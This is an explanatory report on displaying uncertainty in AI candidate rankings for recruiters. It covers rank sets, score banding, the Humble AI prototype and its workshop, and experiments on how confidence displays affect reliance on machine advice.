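None of these methods guarantees that a candidate's true rank lies within the range on the screen. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024), from which Nair and colleagues took the idea of rank sets, does offer such a guarantee. Given enough data, the probability that every true rank lies within its range is at least a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. A rank set in this paper is a range of places, with no probability for each place. If the data establish that three candidates in a pool of 1,000 are better than Ana and 940 are worse, her range runs from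 4th to 60th.

A recruiter can't tell from a range whether Ana is more likely to be 5th or 55th. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that return a fixed set from those that return a probability distribution over rankings.

Chatzi and colleagues ranked 12 language models by how often people preferred their answers. The guarantee depends on checking automated judgements against human ones. In one analysis, GPT-4 judged 6,336 comparisons, and people also judged 990 of them. Using GPT-4's judgements alone gave narrower ranges of ranks, but the most frequent rank differed from a benchmark based on human judgements for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human judgements reduced that number to 3.

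A hiring display that relies only on the software's scores has the same weakness as the version based on GPT-4 alone. To correct it, recruiters would need to compare some candidates by hand. Chatzi and colleagues warn that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items ranked, and that the ranges may be large and overlapping when data are scarce. Comparing every pair on a shortlist of 50 once would take 1,225 comparisons, or about 21 hours at 31 seconds per CV. Even then, the guarantee would apply to the ranking that recruiters prefer, which may not match how well the candidates would perform in the job.

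A recruiter may only need some assurance that the best people are on a shortlist, rather than anyone's exact rank. In *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets*, Kaazempur-Mofrad, Dai and He (2026) describe a procedure that gives university statistics departments this kind of guarantee. In their simulations, a department could interview five candidates. The procedure refits a model on 100 resampled versions of past hiring data to see how much its estimates vary. For each candidate, it then counts the rivals who are better by more than this variation could explain, and it keeps everyone with fewer than five such rivals. The resulting set contains all of the true top five with at least a chosen probability.

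To provide this guarantee, the set may have to contain many more than five people. If a similar set for a shortlist of 50 held 200 names, reading their CVs at 31 seconds each would take an hour and 43 minutes instead of 26 minutes. Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues avoid the extra interviews by cutting the set back to the five candidates with the highest estimates. An ordinary ranking would select the same five, since nobody in the estimated top five can have five clearly better rivals. The guarantee applies to the wider set and not to the final interview list, so a department benefits only if it considers the wider set.

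The framework is also limited as a model for recruiters because it treats a candidate's value to the department as known and measures uncertainty only about whether the candidate would accept an offer. In addition, the candidates and past hiring data were simulated.

### Score banding

Personnel psychologists met the same problem with employment tests in the 1990s. Their solution, *score banding*, treats scores as tied if measurement error could explain the difference between them. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, set out the formula that Cascio and colleagues had proposed in 1991:

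band width = *C* × *s* × √(1 − *r*) × √2

*s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *r* is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. *C* sets the confidence level, with 1.96 for 95 per cent and 1 for 68 per cent. *s* × √(1 − *r*) is the typical error of one score, and √2 is the same factor as in the first Ana and Ben example. With a typical error of three points, the band is 8.3 points wide at 95 per cent confidence. If Ana has the top score of 81, every candidate who scored at least 72.7 counts as tied with her.

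Bands quickly become very wide as test reliability falls. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* notes that when reliability is moderate to low, a band is likely to be wider than the test's standard deviation and to include a large proportion of the applicants. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a band wider than the standard deviation whenever reliability is below about 0.87.

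Aguinis and colleagues objected that the formula accounts for error in the test, but employers want to know how people will perform in the job, and few tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in job performance. People with tied test scores can therefore perform very differently. The same objection applies to masking. Aguinis and colleagues proposed a method that starts from job performance instead. It first works out how far apart two performance ratings must be to differ reliably, then uses the past relationship between test scores and performance to convert that gap into a band of test scores.

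If the test predicts performance well (a correlation of 0.60) and the ratings are highly reliable (0.95), this band is 0.53 standard deviations wide and covers about the top 7 per cent of applicants. If the test predicts performance poorly (0.20) and the ratings are less reliable (0.60), the band is 4.47 standard deviations wide and covers practically everyone. An uncertainty display that accounted for job performance might likewise show a recruiter that the ranking barely separates the candidates.

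Other researchers criticised the new method and defended the traditional one. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) replied by recommending the new method where evidence links test scores to job performance, and the traditional method where such evidence is lacking. A screening platform without performance data would have to use the traditional method, which accounts only for error in the platform's own scores.

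In 1991 Frank L. Schmidt called all banding procedures "fatally flawed logically", because they ignore large differences within a band but treat a small difference at its edge as meaningful. In the example above, 81 and 73 count as tied, but 73 and 72 don't. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* (1995) accepted that banding is inconsistent in this way, but argued that many common systems of measurement and decision-making have the same flaw.

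The dispute was still going ten years later, when *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) set out the views of supporters, critics and neutral observers. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline that summarises the article, lists the further objection that anyone who consistently treated indistinguishable scores as equal would have to put all the applicants in one band. With a band of 8.3 points, 81 ties with 74, 74 ties with 67, and so on down the list. Rank sets avoid this problem because the probabilities can change gradually from one candidate to the next, but a recruiter who stops reading at 50th place creates a sharp cutoff again.

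Much of the controversy concerned what employers did with the ties. Supporters thought banding could make the workforce more diverse with little loss in the quality of selection, because employers could choose among tied applicants on grounds other than the test. In the United States, federal law forbids *race norming*, which means altering test scores so that the average is the same for each race. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, a case about promotion exams, Posner (2001) wrote for a federal appeals court that banding was not in itself race norming and compared it to replacing number grades with letters. He added that it would be illegal if an employer adopted it to make one race's lower scores seem higher. The case did not concern hiring software, but the ruling suggests that an employer's reasons for declaring candidates tied could matter in court.

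Someone still has to choose among the tied candidates. The course outline mentions seniority, experience and random draws as possible criteria, and includes the criticism that subjective criteria make selection less valid. A recruiter who sees 30 tied candidates could read all their CVs in about 15 minutes at the usual speed, or just choose the candidates listed first.

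## What happened when recruiters were shown a prototype?

A recruiter who takes the first names from a group of tied candidates never reads about the others. Nair and colleagues built their prototype to show recruiters some of those overlooked candidates. Its design follows *Humble AI*, an approach that Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, a co-author of the prototype paper, had developed with Jason D'Cruz, John Richards and Kush Varshney. The published record describes recruiters seeing the prototype once, at a half-day workshop. It includes their comments but no measurements of trust or workload.

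### Why cautious systems reject good candidates

A screening system can select someone unsuitable, a *false positive*, or reject someone suitable, a *false negative*. Employers notice false positives because they pay for the wasted interview or the failed hire. They rarely notice false negatives, because the rejected person goes to work somewhere else. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, argue that organisations therefore tune their systems to avoid false positives, and so turn away many people who deserved a chance.

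The argument rests on a standard rule for making decisions under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is suitable, *c*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of selecting an unsuitable person and *c*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of rejecting a suitable one. Selecting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>FP</sub>, and rejecting them has an expected cost of *p* × *c*<sub>FN</sub>. Selecting is cheaper when

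*p* > *c*<sub>FP</sub> / (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>)

If both mistakes cost the same, the system selects anyone who is more likely than not to be suitable. If the employer counts a bad selection as nine times as costly as a missed good candidate, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. The system then rejects everyone with an 80 per cent chance of being suitable, although four out of five of them would have been fine. (Knowles and colleagues write the rule in terms of likelihoods. Their printed formula swaps the two costs, presumably by mistake, since their diagrams follow the standard version.)

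Knowles and colleagues think that a strict threshold does further damage by pushing decisions towards cases where the evidence is weak, so that irrelevant details can decide the outcome. They cite a report that AI rated job candidates in video interviews more favourably if there was a bookcase behind them. The errors are also hard to discover, because an employer who expects most applicants to be unsuitable will take a high rejection rate as a sign that the system works, and the rejected applicants get no chance to prove they were suitable. One rejection can also lead to another, since a filter that penalises people who have been out of work for more than six months assumes that earlier employers had good reasons to turn them down.

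In this theory, people who have been wrongly rejected, or fear they will be, come to resent AI and then distrust it in general. One of the paper's examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software showed money missing at local branches. More than 700 cases ended in prosecution. The example shows how much harm a false accusation can do, but being accused of theft is far more serious than not getting an interview. *Humble AI* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2023) likewise discusses predictions of whether people will repay a loan, appear at a bail hearing or keep children safe. The 2022 paper describes itself as exploratory and has no data comparing public trust in strict and lenient systems.

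Some recruiters share the worry about false negatives. IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports on a survey of 424 British recruiters and employers by the job site CV-Library. In it, 35 per cent of recruiters said that AI tools made them miss strong candidates, though they had no way to check this.

The cost rule doesn't fit a ranked list very well, because the recruiter's time usually fixes the length of the shortlist. If 80 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the recruiter reads 50 CVs, at least 30 suitable people will miss out even if the ranking is perfect. A more generous threshold can't help them unless the recruiter reads further. If she doesn't, every person the software adds to the shortlist displaces someone else.

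### Scepticism, curiosity and commitment

D'Cruz had earlier described "humble trust" as an attitude people should take towards each other. Knowles and colleagues adapted its three elements for machines.

*Scepticism* means assuming that the model lacks information that could matter, and looking for it. A system could keep gathering details about a person until it was certain enough to decide. In Ben's case, someone would ask him about SQL. The paper's own example from recruitment is the Rooney Rule in American football, which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for coaching jobs. The interview gives the team information it would not otherwise have had.

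*Curiosity* means finding out how candidates below the cut-off would have done. An employer could return some rejected candidates to the pool and feed their interview results, or their performance if hired, back into the model. Knowles and colleagues suggest choosing these candidates at random from a grey band around the cut-off, where the system is least sure. The employer would then learn only about rejected candidates close to the cut-off.

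*Commitment* means protecting deserving people from rejection even when that makes the process less efficient. Developers could give false negatives more weight, or the system could pass everyone in the grey band to a person. In the paper's diagrams, a system with a wide grey band makes no more false positives than a very strict system and wrongly rejects far fewer people. However, the diagrams count only the machine's decisions, and a recruiter who judges the remaining cases badly could make the same mistakes.

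Knowles and colleagues acknowledge that the human reviewer's time is costly. They also say that handing uncertain cases to a reviewer works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, and that modern neural networks are notoriously overconfident. Since nobody knows the true outcomes of screening decisions, the prototype's developers can't confirm that it marks the right candidates as uncertain.

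### Applicants' trust and recruiters' trust

The theory also concerns people in Ana and Ben's position, rather than the recruiters who use the prototype. In a footnote, Knowles and colleagues say that they are writing about distrust among "decision subjects", the people a system judges, and that distrust among decision makers is a different matter.

An uncertainty display could easily affect the two groups differently. It might make the recruiter trust the ranking less, so she opens Ben's CV and invites him. By the theory's standards this is a success despite her lower trust, since a deserving person has avoided a wrongful rejection. Or she might find the display refreshingly honest, trust the software more and follow the ranking more closely, in which case the software may go on rejecting the same deserving people.

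Applicants might trust the process more if they knew someone was checking the uncertain cases. Knowles and colleagues suggest making human oversight visible to applicants, in some cases through a conversation with the reviewer. An employer would have to word this carefully. According to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, a study of nearly 250 people by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler concluded that hiring managers should not try to convince applicants that AI is unbiased. Applicants would not believe it and might resent the attempt. They might react differently to an employer admitting that the software is unsure, since that is a different message from claiming that it is fair.

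### Two tables and a toggle

IBM Research in Dublin developed the prototype with Lancaster University and Workable, an Athens company that sells hiring software. Nair and colleagues do not name the platform they studied, but it is very probably Workable's. *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Guarantees*, a CORDIS progress report on AutoFair, the EU project that funded the work, lists Workable's platform as one of the project's test cases.

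The recruiter opens a vacancy from a list and sees the matching candidates. With the toggle off, they appear in order of point score, a format Nair and colleagues kept because recruiters already know it. With the toggle on, the main table is ordered by expected rank, which brings up different candidates. A second table shows candidates with high rank entropy, meaning those whose ranks are most uncertain. The recruiter can change the proportion of high-entropy candidates she sees, depending on how far she wants to explore beyond those the software ranks highest.

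Nair and colleagues don't say whether candidates from the uncertain group replace others on the recruiter's reading list or are added to it, and her workload depends on which. Suppose she reads 50 CVs and sets the control to include ten candidates from the uncertain group. If the ten replace other candidates, she still reads for about 26 minutes, but ten people from the main table lose their places. If they are added to the 50, nobody loses a place, and she needs about five more minutes at 31 seconds per CV. Neither figure includes the time she spends learning what the tables mean.

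Some recruiters might like being able to change how many uncertain candidates the prototype shows. Li and colleagues found that people who used AI to search for candidates felt they had too little control over the matching. The prototype's control is limited to that number, though, so a recruiter who thinks the software undervalues self-taught analysts would have to correct that somewhere else.

The second table also follows the theory only loosely. The grey band contains people close to the cut-off, but entropy doesn't depend on where the cut-off is. A candidate who is equally likely to take any place from 600th to 699th has an entropy of 4.61, above the average for any of the 16 vacancies in the last section, but has no chance of making a shortlist of 50. A table based on entropy alone could fill up with such candidates. A list of candidates with roughly even chances of reaching the top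 50 would be closer to what Knowles and colleagues had in mind.

Curiosity is only partly present in the design. The recruiter sees candidates she would otherwise have missed, but Nair and colleagues do not describe a step that feeds these candidates' interview results back to the model. Without one, the software would be just as likely to undervalue the next self-taught analyst.

### The workshop

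Thirty people attended the workshop, including recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers. The organisers presented the main ideas and the prototype, then led a group discussion, which they recorded with the participants' consent. They asked what recruitment challenges the visualisations revealed and how the participants would resolve them. They also asked what people liked and disliked about the approach, which problems it solved and whether it created new ones. None of these questions was about whether the display would change anyone's decision or how much effort it would take.

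Nair and colleagues report that the specialists were receptive to the main premise of Humble AI. That is some distance from wanting to use the tool. It costs nothing to agree that software should admit its limits, and the participants gave their views after a presentation by the people who had designed the system. The paper does not count how many agreed, and it does not separate the recruiters' opinions from those of the policy makers, who would never have to work with the display. (Its abstract refers to "focus groups made up of recruiters", but the text describes this single, mixed workshop.)

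The participants' descriptions of their work are more informative, because they come from experience and do not depend on how the tool might perform. They described hiring as iterative: recruiters often go back to the business to clarify or amend the specification, and they refine their criteria as they talk to candidates. If each change produces a new ranking, it also produces a new set of uncertain candidates, so a recruiter who has already checked the second table might have to check it again. The participants also said that recruiters typically have little time for any of their decisions and cannot review many candidates in detail. A display that relies on extra reading would take up some of that limited time.

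They also said that they infer things a CV doesn't state. For example, an applicant who cites performance figures and focuses on results may be a structured thinker, but an automated parser will probably miss this. Masking can't reveal such an omission, so the candidate's rank could look certain even though the software has ignored something a recruiter would value.

Much of the discussion was about soft skills, such as communication or teamwork. Specialists from the platform operator pointed out that applicants only mention these skills to claim them. Nobody writes on a CV that they work badly with others, so a claim to work well with others is of little use to a program. Soft skills are also hard to measure, as is "culture fit". For these qualities, an accurate display might mark every candidate as unknown, which wouldn't help recruiters decide whose CV to open, and they would have to find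 out in an interview.

### The model's doubt or the candidate's fault?

One participant objected that, because the interface puts uncertain candidates in a separate table, a recruiter could read the uncertainty as a fact about the person, when the designers mean it as a fact about the model. Ben would then look like an uncertain candidate, when the software has only failed to place him. If recruiters did this, a design intended to protect unusual applicants from wrongful rejection would give recruiters a new reason to reject them. The workshop did not test this prediction.

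Nair and colleagues respond that a revised design could drop the distinction and show candidates from both tables together. This would remove the label, but the recruiter might then see a more varied list without knowing which places were doubtful and whom to check. A note giving the reason for the doubt, such as "His place depends on one line about SQL", might avoid both problems. The recruiter would know what to ask Ben, and the note wouldn't suggest that anything is wrong with him.

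UNU Campus Computing Centre's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* describes a research prototype at the United Nations University that gives such reasons. It compares each CV with the candidate's answers to a written questionnaire. If Ben explained SQL well in his answers but left it off his CV, the software would record a "hidden strength". If his answers were vaguer than his CV, it would record a "divergence", which may mean he overstated his skills. A recruiter can also run the same application through several companies' language models and compare the results. Any disagreement among those results clearly comes from the software rather than the candidate.

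The comparison with the questionnaire sometimes places blame on the candidate, but it identifies the evidence, so the recruiter can look at it and disagree. The tool does not calculate uncertainty in ranks, and the university doesn't use it for real hiring. The description reports no test with recruiters and leaves comparing the tool's assessments with actual hiring outcomes to future work.

### No measurements yet

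The participants expected the IBM prototype to need user training and careful design to be effective, but nobody has shown how effective it would be with either. The workshop had no comparison group using an ordinary ranking, and Nair and colleagues did not measure trust, decisions, time or mental effort. They do not report anyone using the tool to screen candidates.

The abstract nevertheless refers to "the higher cognitive load of a humble AI system" as if it were established, and leaves only the effect on trust to future studies. The assumption is plausible, since recruiters had a second table and more to read. But load could also fall if recruiters used the display to skip checks on candidates whose ranks had little uncertainty. The abstract also refers to trust in the system's outcomes, so a future study could find that this trust had risen without measuring trust calibration.

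The paper by Nair and colleagues does not report that 75 per cent of recruiters found that the approach fostered greater trust in hiring decisions, although the consultancy website OwnYourAI gives that figure in its summary of the work. The figure could not describe the workshop as a whole, since 75 per cent of its 30 participants would be 22.5 people. The paper also reports no gain in calibrated trust.

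As of October 2026, the AutoFair team does not appear to have published a trial in which recruiters screened candidates with uncertainty on display. CORDIS reports 7 journal papers and 13 conference papers accepted between October 2022 and March 2024, as well as preprints. The titles it lists include a demonstration of interactive bias mitigation by several of the prototype's developers, but no such trial. That reporting period ended more than a year before the prototype paper appeared in June 2025, so a later trial would not be on the list.

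## Does showing uncertainty calibrate trust in machine advice?

No trial of the prototype has measured trust, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on other tasks. Participants answered medical questions, guessed strangers' incomes or identified cities in photographs after receiving a machine's advice with some indication of the advice's uncertainty. Showing the uncertainty often changed how people used the advice, but less often made their final answers more accurate.

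### Measuring reliance

In most of these experiments, a person sees a question, receives the machine's advice and gives a final answer. Some experimenters also ask for an answer before the advice appears, to see who changes their mind.

Suppose a recruiter has to choose the better candidate in each of 100 pairs, and every pair has a right answer. She would get 70 right on her own, and the software would get 80. The table shows what happens when she chooses first, sees the software's recommendation and then makes her final choice.

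| Her first choice | Software's recommendation | Number of pairs | Her final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15, so right in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her choice in 4, so right in 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

Her final choice matches the software's in 91 of the 100 pairs, so her *agreement fraction* is 91 per cent. This figure exaggerates the software's influence, because she already agreed with it in 70 pairs. The *switch fraction* counts only the 30 pairs where they disagreed at first. She switched to the software's choice in 21 of them, so her switch fraction is 70 per cent.

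Neither figure shows whether she switched at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also lists two narrower measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to right advice, here 15 times out of 20. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who starts out right resists wrong advice, here 4 times out of 10. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines appropriate reliance by the same two kinds of case. This recruiter accepts good advice readily but defers too often to bad advice. She got 79 answers right, one fewer than the software alone. She would have got 90 if she had switched exactly when she should have.

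Researchers often measure overreliance as agreement with wrong advice. The recruiter agreed with 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but in 10 of those pairs she would have made the same mistake without the software. To distinguish mistakes caused by the advice from mistakes she would have made anyway, an experimenter needs either her answer from before she saw the advice or a comparison group that never sees it.

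Trust questionnaires can miss differences in how often people follow advice. In the first of two experiments, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the confidence scores that people saw beside an AI's suggestions. One group adopted about 40 per cent of the suggestions and another about 70 per cent, yet their ratings of how much they trusted the AI did not differ significantly. An uncertainty display might likewise change a recruiter's shortlist without changing her answers on a trust questionnaire. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that evaluations should look at people's performance and their recovery from errors as well as their stated confidence and trust.

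### When checking the unsure cases helps

Now suppose the software marks 60 of its 100 recommendations as confident and 40 as unsure. It is right in 54 of the confident ones (90 per cent) and 26 of the unsure ones (65 per cent). The recruiter follows the confident recommendations and judges the 40 unsure pairs herself, so overall accuracy depends on how well she judges those pairs.

| Approach | Right out of 60 confident | Right out of 40 unsure | Total right |
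|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Judge the unsure pairs herself, right 70% of the time | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| Judge the unsure pairs herself, right 60% of the time | 54 | 24 | 78 |

She gains two right answers if she is as good at the unsure pairs as at the rest, but loses two if they are harder for her too and she gets only 60 per cent of them right. She breaks even at 65 per cent, the software's accuracy on those pairs. The mark shows her where the software is weak, but she also needs to know whether she is more accurate there. Her behaviour is the same whether she gains or loses, so an experimenter who recorded only that she relied more on the confident recommendations would count both outcomes as a success.

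Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found something like the second outcome in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 40 more, earning five cents for each right answer and losing two for each wrong one.

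After making their own prediction, the workers decided whether to use the AI's instead. Half of them saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The scores were well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues chose cases evenly from five levels of confidence to include plenty of uncertain ones.

When workers saw no confidence scores, they switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. When they saw the scores, they switched much more often if the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent. Between 50 and 80 per cent the scores made little difference, though they seemed to reduce trust slightly at the very bottom of that range. The scores therefore improved trust calibration mainly by encouraging people to follow the AI when it was confident, and did little to make them more careful when it was not. If recruiters reacted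 the same way, they would more readily accept the placements the system was most confident about, but might not check the uncertain ones any more closely.

Final accuracy did not improve significantly. The workers alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent. Cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, and the workers were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was lowest. Where its confidence was highest, they seldom disagreed with it, so the extra switching made little difference. With 36 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

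Zhang and colleagues also gave some workers an advantage over the AI by withholding marital status, the most important fact, from one version of it and telling the workers so. This made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because one extra fact was too small an advantage and the restricted AI was almost as accurate as the full one. In a follow-up, nine workers saw a chart of how each fact had influenced the prediction instead of a confidence score. The chart did not help them tell good predictions from bad, though nine people are too few to establish much.

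A recruiter's advantage over the software depends on why a candidate's rank is uncertain. If Ben's place depends on a single line about SQL, she can read that line and perhaps judge it better than the software did. If his CV contains too little information, she will struggle for the same reason the software does, and may have to ask Ben for more. The workers in the income experiment could not ask for more information.

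### Saying "I'm not sure"

Software can also show uncertainty in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The first of these saw answers without hedging, the second saw half the answers begin with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and the third saw half begin with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but…". Everyone could consult other sources.

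| Measure | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Right answers overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong, and accuracy did not fall on those it got right. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, so the hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

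People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. The two groups' beliefs about how capable and honest the system was barely differed (3.86 compared with 3.90). The group that saw first-person hedges was also the most accurate of the three AI groups, so a vendor that measured only willingness to use the product would judge the hedges a failure despite that accuracy.

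Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can use a reliable signal of doubt. People who saw first-person hedges also did better when the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge. They answered correctly 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent in the group that saw no hedges. The hedges seem to have made people more cautious about the whole system, which is different from calibrating trust case by case.

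General caution helped because the AI was right only half the time. When it was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent. If the AI had been right 80 per cent of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have been about 76 per cent on hedged answers and 82 per cent on unhedged ones. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about one percentage point. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers would do better.

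Wording may also affect whether recruiters attribute uncertainty to the software or to the candidate. At the prototype's workshop, one participant feared that recruiters would read uncertainty as a fact about the candidate. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed doubt, 20.7 per cent of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. Recruiters might therefore be less likely to hold the uncertainty against a candidate if they read "The software can't place Ben reliably" rather than "Ben's place is uncertain". This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment was judging a person. A few participants suspected that the AI hedged only to avoid liability, and recruiters might suspect a vendor of the same thing.

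Microsoft has since adopted first-person hedging in its design guidance, such as "I am 60% confident that…". Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a product's actual users.

### Uncertainty about a word or a step

The prototype gives each candidate a single measure of uncertainty, but a recruiter might find it more useful to see which part of the assessment is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared these approaches in an experiment modelled on that of Kim and colleagues. They gave 192 people, all with degrees but none in medical jobs, eight medical questions from the same source. A language model answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

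Each of the four groups had 48 people. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the answer as a whole. The third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. The fourth saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades where there was more uncertainty in the model's choice of word.

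| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Self-confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of the steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The shaded words, the most detailed of the three displays, significantly increased agreement with the AI. Agreement rose from 82.7 to 88.6 per cent when the AI was right and from 51.7 to 57.3 per cent when it was wrong. The two increases were almost equal, so the display raised reliance without calibrating it.

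The diagram, by contrast, left agreement almost unchanged but led people to check less. They clicked on a link for 31.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 55.7 per cent in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer's reliability instead of looking for outside evidence. Both the diagram and the bar also made people less confident in their own answers.

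No display significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard and the model too confident in its wrong answers. They used the model's uncertainty estimates without selecting good ones, so the test was realistic, but better estimates might have helped. The displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between them.

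The diagram is the most relevant of the three to hiring because it resembles a note such as "His place depends on one line about SQL". Such a note is meant to prompt the recruiter to read Ben's CV, but she might feel she understands the problem and decide from the note alone. A trial of such notes would therefore need to record whether recruiters open the CV as well as whom they choose.

### Several possible answers

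A system can also show uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They used *conformal prediction*, a method that includes enough answers for the set to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, as long as new cases resemble those used to set up the method.

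In its simplest form, the method starts with a model that gives every possible answer a probability. The developers run the model on examples whose right answers they know and find a probability cut-off that about 95 per cent of those answers pass. For a new case, every answer that passes the cut-off goes into a set. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10. For a photograph, if the model gives probabilities of 0.85 for a mug, 0.08 for a bowl and 0.07 for a vase, the set contains only the mug. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the set contains all three, and its larger size indicates greater uncertainty.

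Cresswell and colleagues gave people one of three tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw conformal sets, whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, so the researchers could separate the benefit of seeing alternatives from the benefit of seeing how uncertain the model was. In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three.

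The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.68 answers for photographs, 2.49 for emotions and 1.82 for names. People may have done better partly because they had fewer wrong answers to consider. In practice, shorter sets and information about uncertainty occur together, because a set that adapts to uncertainty can be short in easy cases.

The method has two drawbacks for hiring. It needs known right answers, which employers lack, and it produces a set, like Ana's range of 4th to 60th place, which is hard to act on. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. It is fairly easy to work out how a rational person should use a well-calibrated probability, but much harder for a set.

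### Choosing a format for a ranked list

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, most of whom preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Some switched between meanings during their interview.

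Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Some answers indicated confidence with a label, a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85 or 30) or a sentence beside links to sources. Others had only the links, or no links or indicator. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low confidence.

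On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They rated right answers at about 3.77 and wrong ones at about 3.62, so the stated confidence affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, contrary to what one might expect from the interviews. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust.

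These are small effects on opinions of a single screenshot. Warren and colleagues didn't ask anyone to act on an answer, so their results can't show which format leads to better decisions. In hiring, however, small differences in first impressions may last longer, because a recruiter who skips a good candidate seldom learns of the mistake.

| Format | Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Number ("N times out of 10") | Zhang and colleagues | People followed confident advice more; no significant change in accuracy |
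| Bar for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | Lower self-confidence; no significant change in agreement or accuracy |
| First-person words | Kim and colleagues | Less agreement; higher accuracy |
| Set of possible answers | Cresswell and colleagues | Higher accuracy than with fixed sets of three |
| High or low label | Warren and colleagues | Slightly more initial trust than with percentages; no decisions measured |

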